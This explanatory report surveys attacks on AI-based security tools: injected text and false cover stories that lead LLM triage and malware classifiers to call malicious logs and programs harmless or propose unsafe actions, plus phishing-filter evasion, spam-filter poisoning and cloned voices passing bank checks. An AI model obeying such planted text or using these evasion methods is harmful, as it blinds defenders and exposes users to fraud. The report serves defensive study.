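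Summaries were the most vulnerable output. Forged structure corrupted 96% of them without a defence and 38% under the fixed answers, which Pandey and Bhujang regard as their strongest defence. They warn that a monitor searching for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures, since the model mostly left out the attack or softened its description. That warning may be too strong, because the one summary with forged structure that they print does call the traffic benign, even though they counted no explicit harmless verdicts among such summaries.

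Averaged over all texts and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with labels, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because half the texts rarely worked even with no defence. For false authority and forged structure alone, the averages are 50.5%, 33.2%, 22.5% and 23.5%, in the same order. An attacker who used only those two would therefore still succeed almost a quarter of the time against the keyword filter or fixed answers, and fixed answers would be no better than the filter.

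Fixed answers even made the false-authority attack more effective. It hid 15% of malicious logs from the classifier with labels alone and 33% with fixed answers, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a choice between only two labels pushed the model towards "benign", but their description of the method lists three labels, including "suspicious", so the cause remains unclear.

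The researchers also built a simulator that predicted the model's behaviour from earlier publications on prompt injection. It predicted that plain commands would hide 92% of malicious logs from the undefended classifier, but they hid none. Across the three tasks, its predictions were off by 22 to 30 percentage points on average. Model behaviour had changed since those publications, and it may well have changed again since GPT-4o-mini.

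The experiment has other limits. Its logs came from templates, whereas real logs contain cut-off and reformatted entries, which might help or hinder an attack. The model also classified each log on its own. In Apurba and colleagues' test of a detector that looks up past traffic, injected text lost most of its effect when the model also received four clean records. Pandey and Bhujang don't report how the model classified the 80 harmless logs in each condition, so some of a defence's advantage could have come from raising more false alarms.

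### Cover stories and newer models

More recent tests confirm that plain commands are weak against at least some models, but they also show that false cover stories are harder to defend against. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a cover story to a part of each malicious file that never runs, presenting the program as a legitimate security product. The disguise is plausible because real security products also watch what other programs do and resist removal.

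Choi and colleagues gave three models a structured description of each file. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs before any alteration. With the cover story, it called 30 of those 35 harmless. Plain commands in the same place changed none of the 35 verdicts to harmless. The cover story also worked on 16 of 40 Linux programs.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted better, but even when their verdicts stayed the same, they rated the altered programs as less severe and expressed less confidence. A lower severity rating can still help an attacker, because security teams often deal with the most severe alerts first. All three models already have successors, which may behave differently.

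The cover story contains no instruction, so by the definitions used here it is evasion through false evidence, not prompt injection. It could still mislead a model that separated data from instructions perfectly. Even an unsophisticated attacker can try something similar. The line in the npm package and the comment in FRUITSHELL both made false claims about what the code was, although neither explained the suspicious parts in detail.

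### Separating data from instructions

Labels around untrusted text help, as Pandey and Bhujang's results show, but much of the problem remains. Santos-Grueiro found the same with tools for reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Two models each examined 20 small programs containing text meant to provoke an unsafe action. They proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases, and never when the text was absent. When the system presented the programs' contents strictly as data, they still proposed it in 15 cases.

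A check outside the model then stopped all 15, while allowing all 40 matching requests that came from an analyst. The check allowed or blocked each action based on where the request came from, so persuasive text had no effect on it. Churchill draws the same conclusion from the Tenet demonstration, arguing that the agent should have been able to propose a DNS change but not approve it.

A permission check protects against harmful actions better than against wrong judgements. A triage tool that closes an alert changes nothing on the network, so a permission system may not count the closure as an action. If it does, a person or a program has to approve each closure. A person who reads only the model's summary before approving is relying on text that the attacker may have influenced.

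Defenders can also look for the injected text itself. Fetterman argues that it must be plain text and is therefore always detectable, and Koi caught the npm package this way. But a filter may not recognise everything a model can read. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested a pattern filter and a neural classifier on 20 generated programs and, as Santos-Grueiro reports, found ways around both. A cover story is even harder to filter because it contains no suspicious command and resembles ordinary product documentation. Filters are still worth having because so many attackers copy each other's wording. Removing hidden text from emails before an assistant reads them should also stop the crudest cases.

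### Treating a refusal as an alarm

Cohen recommends that a scanner never count a refusal as a pass, and instead send the file to conventional analysis, to a sandbox (an isolated computer where the file can run safely) or to a person. The attackers behind Hades and GuardBreaker included text meant to make the model stop reading, but under this rule a refusal would have drawn more attention to the file.

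The rule also needs to cover incomplete answers. ESET describes an npm package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to reach the limit of how much text a model can process at once. A model might analyse such a file without refusing, yet never reach the malicious code. A safer rule would pass a file only if the model had read all of it and returned a valid verdict.

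Attackers could use refusals to flood human reviewers. Anyone can add a forbidden request to a harmless file, and if every refusal goes to a person, a few hundred such files would occupy a team for days. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards steps that need human review. Sending refused files to a sandbox or a second model first would reduce the burden. Cohen's results suggest that another model will often read what the first one refused, though an attacker could include requests that trigger refusals in several models.

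### Requiring evidence for a harmless verdict

Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring a model to cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "harmless". They didn't test this, but Santos-Grueiro tested a related rule that accepted a claim about what a program can do only if enough suitable records supported it.

The first version of the check accepted 23 of 40 false claims because it counted several records from the same place in the program as separate support. When it grouped records with a shared origin and counted each group once, it accepted none of the false claims and kept all 40 true ones. In a further test with three real analysis tools, the version without grouping accepted all 32 false claims based on the tools' combined output. The version with grouping accepted none, because it counted the same planted sentence displayed by three tools as one piece of evidence.

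These were small synthetic programs with an accurate record of where everything came from. Grouping also can't prove that the remaining records are independent, since the attacker wrote the whole file. A verdict that a program is harmless is harder to support than a claim that it can steal passwords, because the verdict rests largely on finding nothing wrong.

Asking the model to be sceptical is a weaker defence. Choi and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to verify claims, and it roughly halved the number of "harmless" verdicts. But 42.9% of the malicious programs still passed, which would be 15 of the 35. How far evidence can be trusted depends on who could have written it. An attacker chooses the product name in a file and the browser name in a web request, but can't normally produce another company's valid digital signature or alter the server's record of how it responded.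 A rule that accepted only evidence an attacker can't normally forge would be much stricter, but it would leave many harmless files and alerts without enough support to close them.

### Combining models with conventional analysis

Conventional tools are unaffected by a file's description of itself. A sandbox would have recorded the npm package sending data to an outside address regardless of its comments, and the cover stories in Choi and colleagues' test did not change how the programs behaved. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Markovic that some of these older methods may also be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

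However, the layers don't always fail independently, because one modification can weaken two at once. Choi and colleagues' alterations also got ten of 39 previously detected programs past Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. What the cover story said had no effect on Defender, but adding it changed the structure of the file, which disrupted signature matching.

An operator also has to decide what happens when the model and the other tools disagree. The safest rule would let the model raise an alert's priority but never lower it, so injected text and cover stories would gain an attacker very little. But the model then couldn't close false alarms, such as the 9,999 a day in the earlier example, and closing them is the main reason to automate triage. As a compromise, Pandey and Bhujang suggest treating the model's output only as advice when a detection is of high severity. The model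 could still close minor alerts, so an attacker whose first steps looked minor could still benefit from misleading it.

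## Machine-written phishing and the detection of machine-written text

Most phishing emails try to deceive a person, not an AI assistant. The sender poses as a bank, a colleague or a supplier and asks the recipient to click a link, open a file or pay a bill. Language models now write many of these messages, and some security companies hope to catch them by detecting that a machine wrote them. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) argued that knowing whether a machine wrote an email might be a valuable signal for a spam filter. This would work only if software could recognise machine-written text reliably and honest people wrote most of their own emails.

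### What an email filter judges

*Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) groups the evidence that filters use into sender information, technical headers, links, content and writing style. Filters commonly scan attachments too, and many check whether the sender and recipient have corresponded before.

SPF and DKIM are standard checks that a message came from a server authorised by the sending domain, but they can't show that the domain's owner is honest. One phishing email that impersonated OpenAI passed both, according to Barracuda's *Cybercriminals impersonate OpenAI in large-scale phishing attack* (2024), because the attackers' server was authorised to send mail for the suspicious domain they used.

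A language model mainly changes the content and style of a phishing email. It can't supply a trusted domain, a history of correspondence or a harmless link. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that machine-written phishing emails resembled legitimate ones more closely in wording than older phishing emails did.

A model also makes it cheap to vary the messages in a campaign. When thousands of people receive the same text, a mail provider that identifies one copy can delete the rest. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used web search results about roughly 4,000 university employees to generate a different email for each, at about three cents per email. The emails still shared a small set of invented senders and domains, and the researchers note that the sender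 names alone could have given a filter a reliable signal.

### Poisoning a spam filter with ordinary words

Filters that learn from wording were vulnerable long before language models. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that gave each word *w* a score between 0 (honest) and 1 (spam):

score(w) = s ÷ (s + h)

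Here *s* is the proportion of spam in the training data that contains the word, and *h* is the same proportion for honest mail. Suppose the filter was trained on 5,000 emails of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 100 honest ones and ten spam ones. The word's score is 0.09. If an attacker sends 100 more spam emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.52. SpamBayes moved the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combined the scores of the words that best distinguished spam from honest mail into a score for the whole message.

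In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The operator correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 of these emails in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The emails were so long that the attack was more conspicuous than its 1% share suggests. When they made up 2% of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

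A focused attack needs far fewer words, because its goal is to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. The researchers added 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000, which is 6% of the original number (they report 16%). When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets.

One defence trained a small filter with and without each new email, and rejected any email that caused too many errors on legitimate mail. In the test, it rejected every dictionary-attack email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack, which causes errors only when the target email arrives. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to the data. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then classed almost all spam as "unsure".

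Some current filters still learn from what attackers send. Cloudflare describes a system in which language models find new variants of malicious wording and feed them to a smaller, faster filtering model. Newer models can also depend heavily on individual words. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), filters based on the language models BERT and GPT-2 normally missed about 1% of spam in one collection of emails. They missed all of it in an evasion attack, in which the researchers added certain words or sentences to the beginning of the emails without poisoning the training data.

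### Machine-written phishing against filters

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite the subject and body of old phishing emails. They kept the sender and recipient the same, so only the wording changed. GPT-4o removed urgent language and greeted people by name. Every filter they tested, including Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, did worse on the rewritten emails.

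In a study published in 2025, Opara, Modesti and Golightly sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o to three mail services. Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%, according to Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*. Yahoo also blocked 58–66% of the legitimate machine-written emails, so it may have been reacting to something both kinds of email shared, such as an unfamiliar sender. The university's account includes no human-written phishing for comparison, so the results don't show that machine authorship helped the emails get through.

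Czybik and colleagues sent 3,949 of their test emails through a university's commercial spam filter, which flagged one. They don't report results separately for machine-written and human-written messages. The links led to a harmless training page, so a filter that inspected the destination would have found no malware or copied login page. A criminal's emails would probably be caught somewhat more often, but the result suggests that the text of an email from a new sender is rarely suspicious enough by itself for a filter to block it.

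For the main experiment, the researchers set the filter to let every email through and counted clicks. They report click rates of 10.0% for emails personalised by a model, 3.7% for a generic machine-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. The real advantage of personalisation was probably closer to 1.8 times than the almost threefold these figures suggest, because most generic emails went to people with no public information online, who clicked less. Among people who did have public information, the click rate was about 10% for personalised emails and about 6% for generic ones. The 100 personalised emails that a researcher wrote by hand had a higher click rate than the models' emails, at 24.2%.

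Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, reports much higher rates from a test with 101 people. Personalised emails written by a model and those written by human experts both reached 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. The two studies differ on whether models match skilled people, but in both, tailoring the message to the recipient mattered a great deal.

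In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the broadest comparison of filters, testing five academic and five industrial detectors without retraining them. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its classifications agree with the correct labels. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative score is worse. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written mail than on human-written mail. However, the two kinds of mail came from different datasets, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

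The researchers also ran more controlled tests. In one, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in several ways. In another, they kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model that wrote the emails. The table shows results for two academic detectors, SecureNet and ScamLLM, and two widely used spam filters.

| Detector | Human-written mail | Rewritten with synonyms | Rewritten freely | Written by DeepSeek | Written by GPT-5.4 | Written by Llama |
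|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

No single model or rewriting method was the hardest for every detector. Free rewriting defeated ScamLLM but barely affected SpamAssassin. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written mail, caught only 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote. Another academic detector caught 87.8% of it, but its overall score was only 0.20, so it probably also flagged a lot of legitimate mail. A company that tests its filter on emails from one model learns little about how the filter will handle emails from another.

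These detectors were given mostly text, but in normal use some would have had more evidence. SpamAssassin and Rspamd, for example, usually also check the sending server. The scores are therefore a better guide to how much wording affects detection than to how much phishing reaches inboxes.

Chen and colleagues also examined the emails that got past PhishingV3, the best industrial detector. Compared with the phishing it caught, the messages it missed were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent language. They also contained fewer explicit requests to log in or submit information. A conversational style made no significant difference. The detector seems to have relied on familiar phishing vocabulary, and a model can easily generate the same request without it.

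### Language models as filters

A language model might recognise a suspicious request however the attacker words it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of Heiding's study, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false positives. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, and a model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate email would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

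*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) used more legitimate mail and found many more false alarms, especially in languages other than English.

| Model | Recall, English | False positive rate, English | False positive rate, Chinese | False positive rate, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 2% | 17% | 31% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 24% | 45% | 44% |

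The percentages are consistent with a test set of nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones. Recall figures based on nine emails mean very little, but the false positive rates, based on 170, are more informative. The researchers conclude that such models can reach 95% accuracy, but a program that labelled every email in this set legitimate would do just as well. Stronger models have since replaced all three and may raise fewer false alarms.

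Results also depend on how the operator instructs the model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested models that handled mail without human review against phishing written by a language model. Under some standing instructions, the models failed more than 97% of the time. Those instructions had been optimised to make them fail, so this is a worst case, but it means that a catch rate describes a particular configuration as much as a model.

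### How software recognises machine-written text

Some detectors of machine-written text are classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they may need retraining when a new language model appears.

Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the passage and estimates, at each point, the probability of the word that actually comes next. A common summary is perplexity:

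perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Here *p*₁ to *p*_N are the probabilities of the *N* tokens, the words or word fragments that models process. Low perplexity means the text was easy to predict, which is typical of machine writing. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, makes many small changes to a passage and checks how they affect its probability. Machine-written text tends to sit near a local peak in probability, so most changes make it less probable, while changes to human text have a less consistent effect. These methods need no training examples, but they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, which a mail filter rarely has. Watermarks, which a later section covers, work only if whoever runs the model cooperates.

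### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

A mail filter can't tolerate many false alarms, so the most useful tests fix the false positive rate at a low level and report recall. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) tested eight detectors, each set to flag 1% of human text, on machine text that another model had simply paraphrased. Recall ranged from 5% to 62%, even though AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. One detector with an AUC of 0.88 caught only 14% of the paraphrased text.

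Rewriting text specifically to evade detectors works even better. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) cites a test in which Ranganath and Ramesh trained a model to rewrite text until detectors accepted it, which cut the detectors' average recall to 0.1% at the same false positive rate. Commercial "humanizer" services offer something similar to people who can't train a model.

Detectors can also miss text from unfamiliar generators when it hasn't been paraphrased. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested six detectors on text from DeepSeek. Two had very low accuracy and another scored around 60%. Three detectors were then tested on 49 samples rewritten by a paraphrasing tool's "humanize" mode, and they caught 71%, 58% and 52%. This test was small and did not hold the false positive rate at a set level.

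Evidence on short texts is even thinner, which is a problem for judging how well detectors work on email. Many of the detectors in the DeepSeek study require a minimum length. Much of the research uses longer passages, such as the 300-token news articles in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). The emails that Afane and colleagues took from one phishing collection were at most 350 characters long, or fewer than 100 tokens. Detectors will probably do worse on messages this short because they have fewer words to measure.

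The false positive rate may also be much higher than 1% on real mail. *Attacking Only Half the Data* criticises the usual test design, in which researchers rewrite the machine text but leave the human text unchanged, even though people also run their own writing through language models. In one test it cites, GLTR, a detector based on predictability, flagged 6.8% of human text before a model lightly edited it and 40.9% afterwards. The paper also cites research from 2023 in which detectors flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native speakers. A company that blocked mail flagged by such detectors would block many of its foreign customers.

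### How much one email can reveal

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better detectors can't fully solve the problem, because detection has a mathematical limit that depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine writing. For any set of possible texts, a person and a machine each have some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

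A detector effectively chooses a set of texts to flag, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Recall also can't exceed 1. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

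As models imitate people more closely, the total variation distance between machine-written and human-written text should fall, and the best possible detector gets worse. An attacker can reduce this distance further by training a model on the writing of a particular group, such as a company's staff.

The bound is sound, but how much it matters depends on the value of TV, which is very hard to measure. Detection results do give a minimum. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, a detector from OpenAI still caught 60% of paraphrased passages at a 1% false positive rate, so TV for those passages must have been at least 0.59. The passages came from models that are now very old, and TV may differ for current ones.

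Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to applying it to one text at a time. If a detector has *n* independent texts from the same source, small differences accumulate, and the TV between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. To reach an AUC of *A* when the TV for a single text is δ, the number of texts has to grow in proportion to

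(1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − A))

Halving δ therefore requires four times as many texts. The formula leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give an exact number. Suppose a weak detector flags 60% of machine-written emails and 40% of human-written ones, a difference of 0.2. It is nearly useless on a single email. But given 100 independent emails from one source, an operator could classify the source as a machine if the detector flagged at least 52 of them. This rule would catch about 96% of machine sources and misclassify about 1% of human ones.

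The two papers reach compatible conclusions about different situations. A recipient with one email from an unknown sender faces the limit Sadasivan and colleagues describe. Longer text makes detection easier, but the sentences of a short email all concern the same request, so they aren't independent samples. A mail provider that sees a whole campaign is closer to the situation Chakraborty and colleagues consider.

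Even then, the provider must know which emails belong together. If an attacker uses many accounts, the theory gives no method for grouping the messages. If the provider can group them by domain, sender name or link, it has already found the campaign and has less need to know whether a machine wrote the text. The emails may also be variations on one draft, in which case 100 of them contain much less information than 100 independent texts. Pooling probably works best for an account with a long history, such as a social media bot, which is the example Chakraborty and colleagues use.

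### Whether machine authorship is evidence of harm

Suppose a perfect detector existed. Its value to a mail filter would depend on how often attackers use language models compared with everyone else.

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught, to estimate how many were machine-written. They used emails from before the release of ChatGPT to check how often each detector wrongly flagged human writing. By April 2025, models were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which an attacker impersonates a colleague or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to correct typos and grammar, not to change their strategies. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that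 found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails, but that category could be much broader than emails written by a model.

The university researchers studied only malicious mail. A comparable figure for honest mail doesn't seem to exist and would be hard to obtain without reading private correspondence, so the table shows several possible values for it. Each factor is the machine-written share of malicious mail divided by the machine-written share of honest mail. When a perfect detector identifies an email as machine-written, the odds that it is malicious are multiplied by this factor.

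| Share of honest mail that machines write | Change in the odds of spam | Change in the odds of business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 10 | × 2.8 |
| 14% | × 3.6 | × 1.0 |
| 25% | × 2.0 | × 0.6 |
| 51% | × 1.0 | × 0.3 |

If machines write a quarter of honest mail, a positive result only doubles the odds that an email is spam, and it lowers the odds of business email compromise, which is often the more costly attack. The estimates of how much malicious mail is machine-written are conservative and date from 2025. That share has probably risen since, but so has the machine-written share of honest mail. Because phishing is rare in most inboxes, the great majority of machine-written emails would be harmless at any plausible values of these shares.

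Machine writing also makes persuasive language a weaker sign of phishing. Chen and colleagues scored emails for persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or friendliness. In human-written email, phishing scored higher than legitimate messages on every combination they reported. In machine-written email this difference largely disappeared, because models had made legitimate messages more persuasive too, often by a larger amount. A filter trained to flag a warm, confident tone would now also flag many ordinary business emails.

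Chen and colleagues suggest that filters should try to identify what a message asks the recipient to do, however it is worded. A request to change a supplier's bank details should be checked, whether a person or a model wrote it. Czybik and colleagues expect some phishing to get through regardless, and recommend limiting what an attacker can do once a recipient clicks. With multi-factor authentication, for example, a stolen password isn't enough to log in.

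## Cloned voices against speaker verification

Some banks let telephone customers log in with their voice. Recognising machine-made material is more useful here than in a mail filter, because a caller who plays a synthetic voice to a login system is probably trying to deceive it, while a machine-written email may well be honest. Criminals also use cloned voices to deceive employees, but those calls needn't get past any automated check. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) mentions a reported fraud of this kind against the head of a British energy company.

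### From a recording to a similarity score

Speaker verification tests whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. When a customer enrols, a neural network converts a sample of their speech into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The network has learned to produce similar vectors for recordings of one person and dissimilar vectors for different people. At each login, the system converts the new recording into another vector and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

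similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the caller if the similarity is above a threshold.

The speaker-verification network is trained to distinguish between people, not to detect synthetic speech. A cloning program imitates the characteristics that make a voice recognisable, so the network maps a good clone to a vector close to the customer's. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading verifier that wrongly accepted only 0.01% of genuine speech from other people. Clones from three programs passed it at high rates. Their average similarity to the real voice was above 0.55, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6–0.8. Raising the threshold would stop some clones, but it would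 also reject customers with a cold or a bad phone line. The attack needed 10–30 minutes of the victim's speech, which many people have posted online.

### The equal error rate

Researchers usually summarise a verifier's performance with the equal error rate (EER). As the acceptance threshold rises, the system accepts fewer impostors but rejects more customers, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. With an EER of 5%, the system accepts 5% of impostors and rejects 5% of customers at that threshold. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. For a detector of synthetic speech, the two errors are accepting fakes and rejecting genuine speech.

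In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) measured an equal error rate (EER) of 5% for a standard verifier against ordinary impostors, and much higher rates against cloned voices. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) cites an older test in which a verifier's EER rose from 6.1% with human impostors to 32.6% with synthetic speech.

The equal error rate is an imperfect guide to real use because researchers find the threshold after the test, when they know which recordings are fake, whereas a bank has to choose one beforehand.

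### Logging in to real banks

In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He had uploaded five minutes of speech to a free service from ElevenLabs, and the clone worked after some adjustment. In April, a voice clone of the Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern passed her bank's voice check, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

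In late 2024, a BBC reporter repeated the experiment by calling Santander and playing a cloned voice that said "my voice is my password" (BBC, *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*). Santander's system accepted the clone, and so did Halifax's.

These tests show that cloned voices can fool deployed systems, but not how often. The journalists cloned their own voices and used their own accounts, and a failed attempt would probably not have been reported. Santander's system had also recognised the reporter's registered phone number, which a criminal would have had to fake or steal.

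The banks don't appear to have said publicly what they changed afterwards. Halifax and Lloyds belong to the same group, so any changes the group made after the 2023 test did not stop a clone at Halifax more than a year and a half later. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) reports that banks were reconsidering identity checks more generally by September 2026.

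### Combining two checks

A bank can add a separate detector that checks for traces of speech synthesis, regardless of whose voice it is. The caller must then pass both this check and speaker verification to get in.

Suppose a clone passes the verifier 90% of the time and the detector 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, it passes both 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. If the clones that fool the detector also tend to fool the verifier, the rate is higher, but it can't exceed 10% because the detector stops the other 90%.

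Dependence between the verifier's and the detector's errors matters more when the verifier is stricter. If only 30% of clones pass the verifier and the detector misses 10%, independent errors would let 3% through both, but the true figure could be as high as 10%. A high figure is plausible because a very good clone may both sound like the victim and lack obvious traces of synthesis. The figure can also fall below 3% if altering a clone to fool the detector makes it sound less like the victim.

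Repeated calls also help an attacker. If each call has a 9% chance of success and the results are independent, an attacker who calls ten times has a 61% chance of getting in at least once. Replaying the same recording would probably give much the same result each time, but an attacker can generate new ones, so a bank needs to limit attempts. The second check also shuts out more customers. If each check independently rejects 3% of them, almost 6% fail to get in.

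### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

The best-known public tests of synthetic-speech detectors come from ASVspoof, a series of research challenges that began in 2015. Teams submit scores for recordings without knowing which are fake. The fifth edition, in 2024, drew 53 teams. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results in detail.

Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in a studio. This one used audiobook readings by almost 2,000 people with their own equipment.

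| Part of the data | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

Most attacks used text-to-speech, which reads a text aloud in the victim's voice, or voice conversion, which changes one person's speech into another's voice. Many of their builders tuned the clones against stand-in verifiers and detectors. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks also applied a filter designed to mislead a detector, a verifier or both. None of the 16 appeared in the training or development data. The organisers compressed some of the evaluation recordings with codecs, including several used for phone calls.

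Two detectors that had done well in earlier editions of the challenge, AASIST and RawNet2, had equal error rates of 29.12% and 36.04%. The best team to use only the challenge's own data reached 8.61%. The best result in the open category, which allowed models trained on large outside collections of speech, was 2.59%.

The difficulty of an unseen attack had little to do with how modern it was. MaryTTS, an old program that joins pieces of recorded speech, was the hardest for teams limited to the challenge's data, while two recent cloning systems were the easiest. In the open category, MaryTTS was among the easiest and a version of the cloning program YourTTS was the hardest, even though another version of YourTTS had supplied some of the development data.

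Wang and colleagues compared codecs using a score that is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for one that accepts every recording. Encodec, which uses a neural network, was the hardest codec for detectors. Among the better half of open entries, the median score was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 with most other codecs. Codecs that keep only the narrow frequency range of an ordinary phone call were the next hardest.

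The winner of the open category would have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had set in advance, because its scores all lay between 0 and 1 and the threshold was about −0.64. This problem was not visible in its EER of 2.59%, and a simple conversion of the scores fixed most of it.

A separate track tested verifiers and detectors together. Adding AASIST to the organisers' verifier only reduced the error score from 0.687 to 0.681, on a scale where accepting every caller scores 1. The best entry scored 0.076. Among entries that reported separate scores for the two checks, the best could be set to reject 4.32% of customers while accepting the same share of other people and of clones, according to Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper.

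After the challenge, four of the five best teams in the open category ran their detectors on samples from other collections.

| Test recordings | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9% | 14.7% |

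The detectors had partly learned the peculiarities of one collection, so they did worse even on attacks from 2015. Improvements in cloning are therefore only part of the problem.

### Detectors in late 2026

A commercial detector has since done far better on the same challenge. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, ran their company's detector on all 680,774 evaluation recordings and measured an EER of 0.14%. At its normal threshold, it missed 302 fakes and flagged 219 genuine recordings as fake. The YourTTS attack produced 146 of the missed fakes, though the detector caught 99.58% of that attack's clones. YourTTS was also the hardest attack for the academic system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), whose EER was 7.74% on YourTTS and 3.60% overall.

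Other companies' detectors have improved about as fast. In September 2025, Dowerah and colleagues reported equal error rates on ASVspoof 5 of 9.92% for a detector from Whispeak and 16.29% for one from Resemble AI. By November 2026, newer versions had reached 0.71% and 0.45% on the same leaderboard.

The ASVspoof 5 recordings and the correct answers are now public, so a company could have trained its detector on them or on very similar material. A leaderboard run by Podonos avoids part of this problem by keeping its answers secret. It uses 4,524 short English clips, half of them from about 25 current speech generators. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard's results for 28 detectors as of 29 October 2026. The table shows a selection, with each detector at its default threshold.

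| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Fake clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| deetech.ai | 0.4% | 0.4% |
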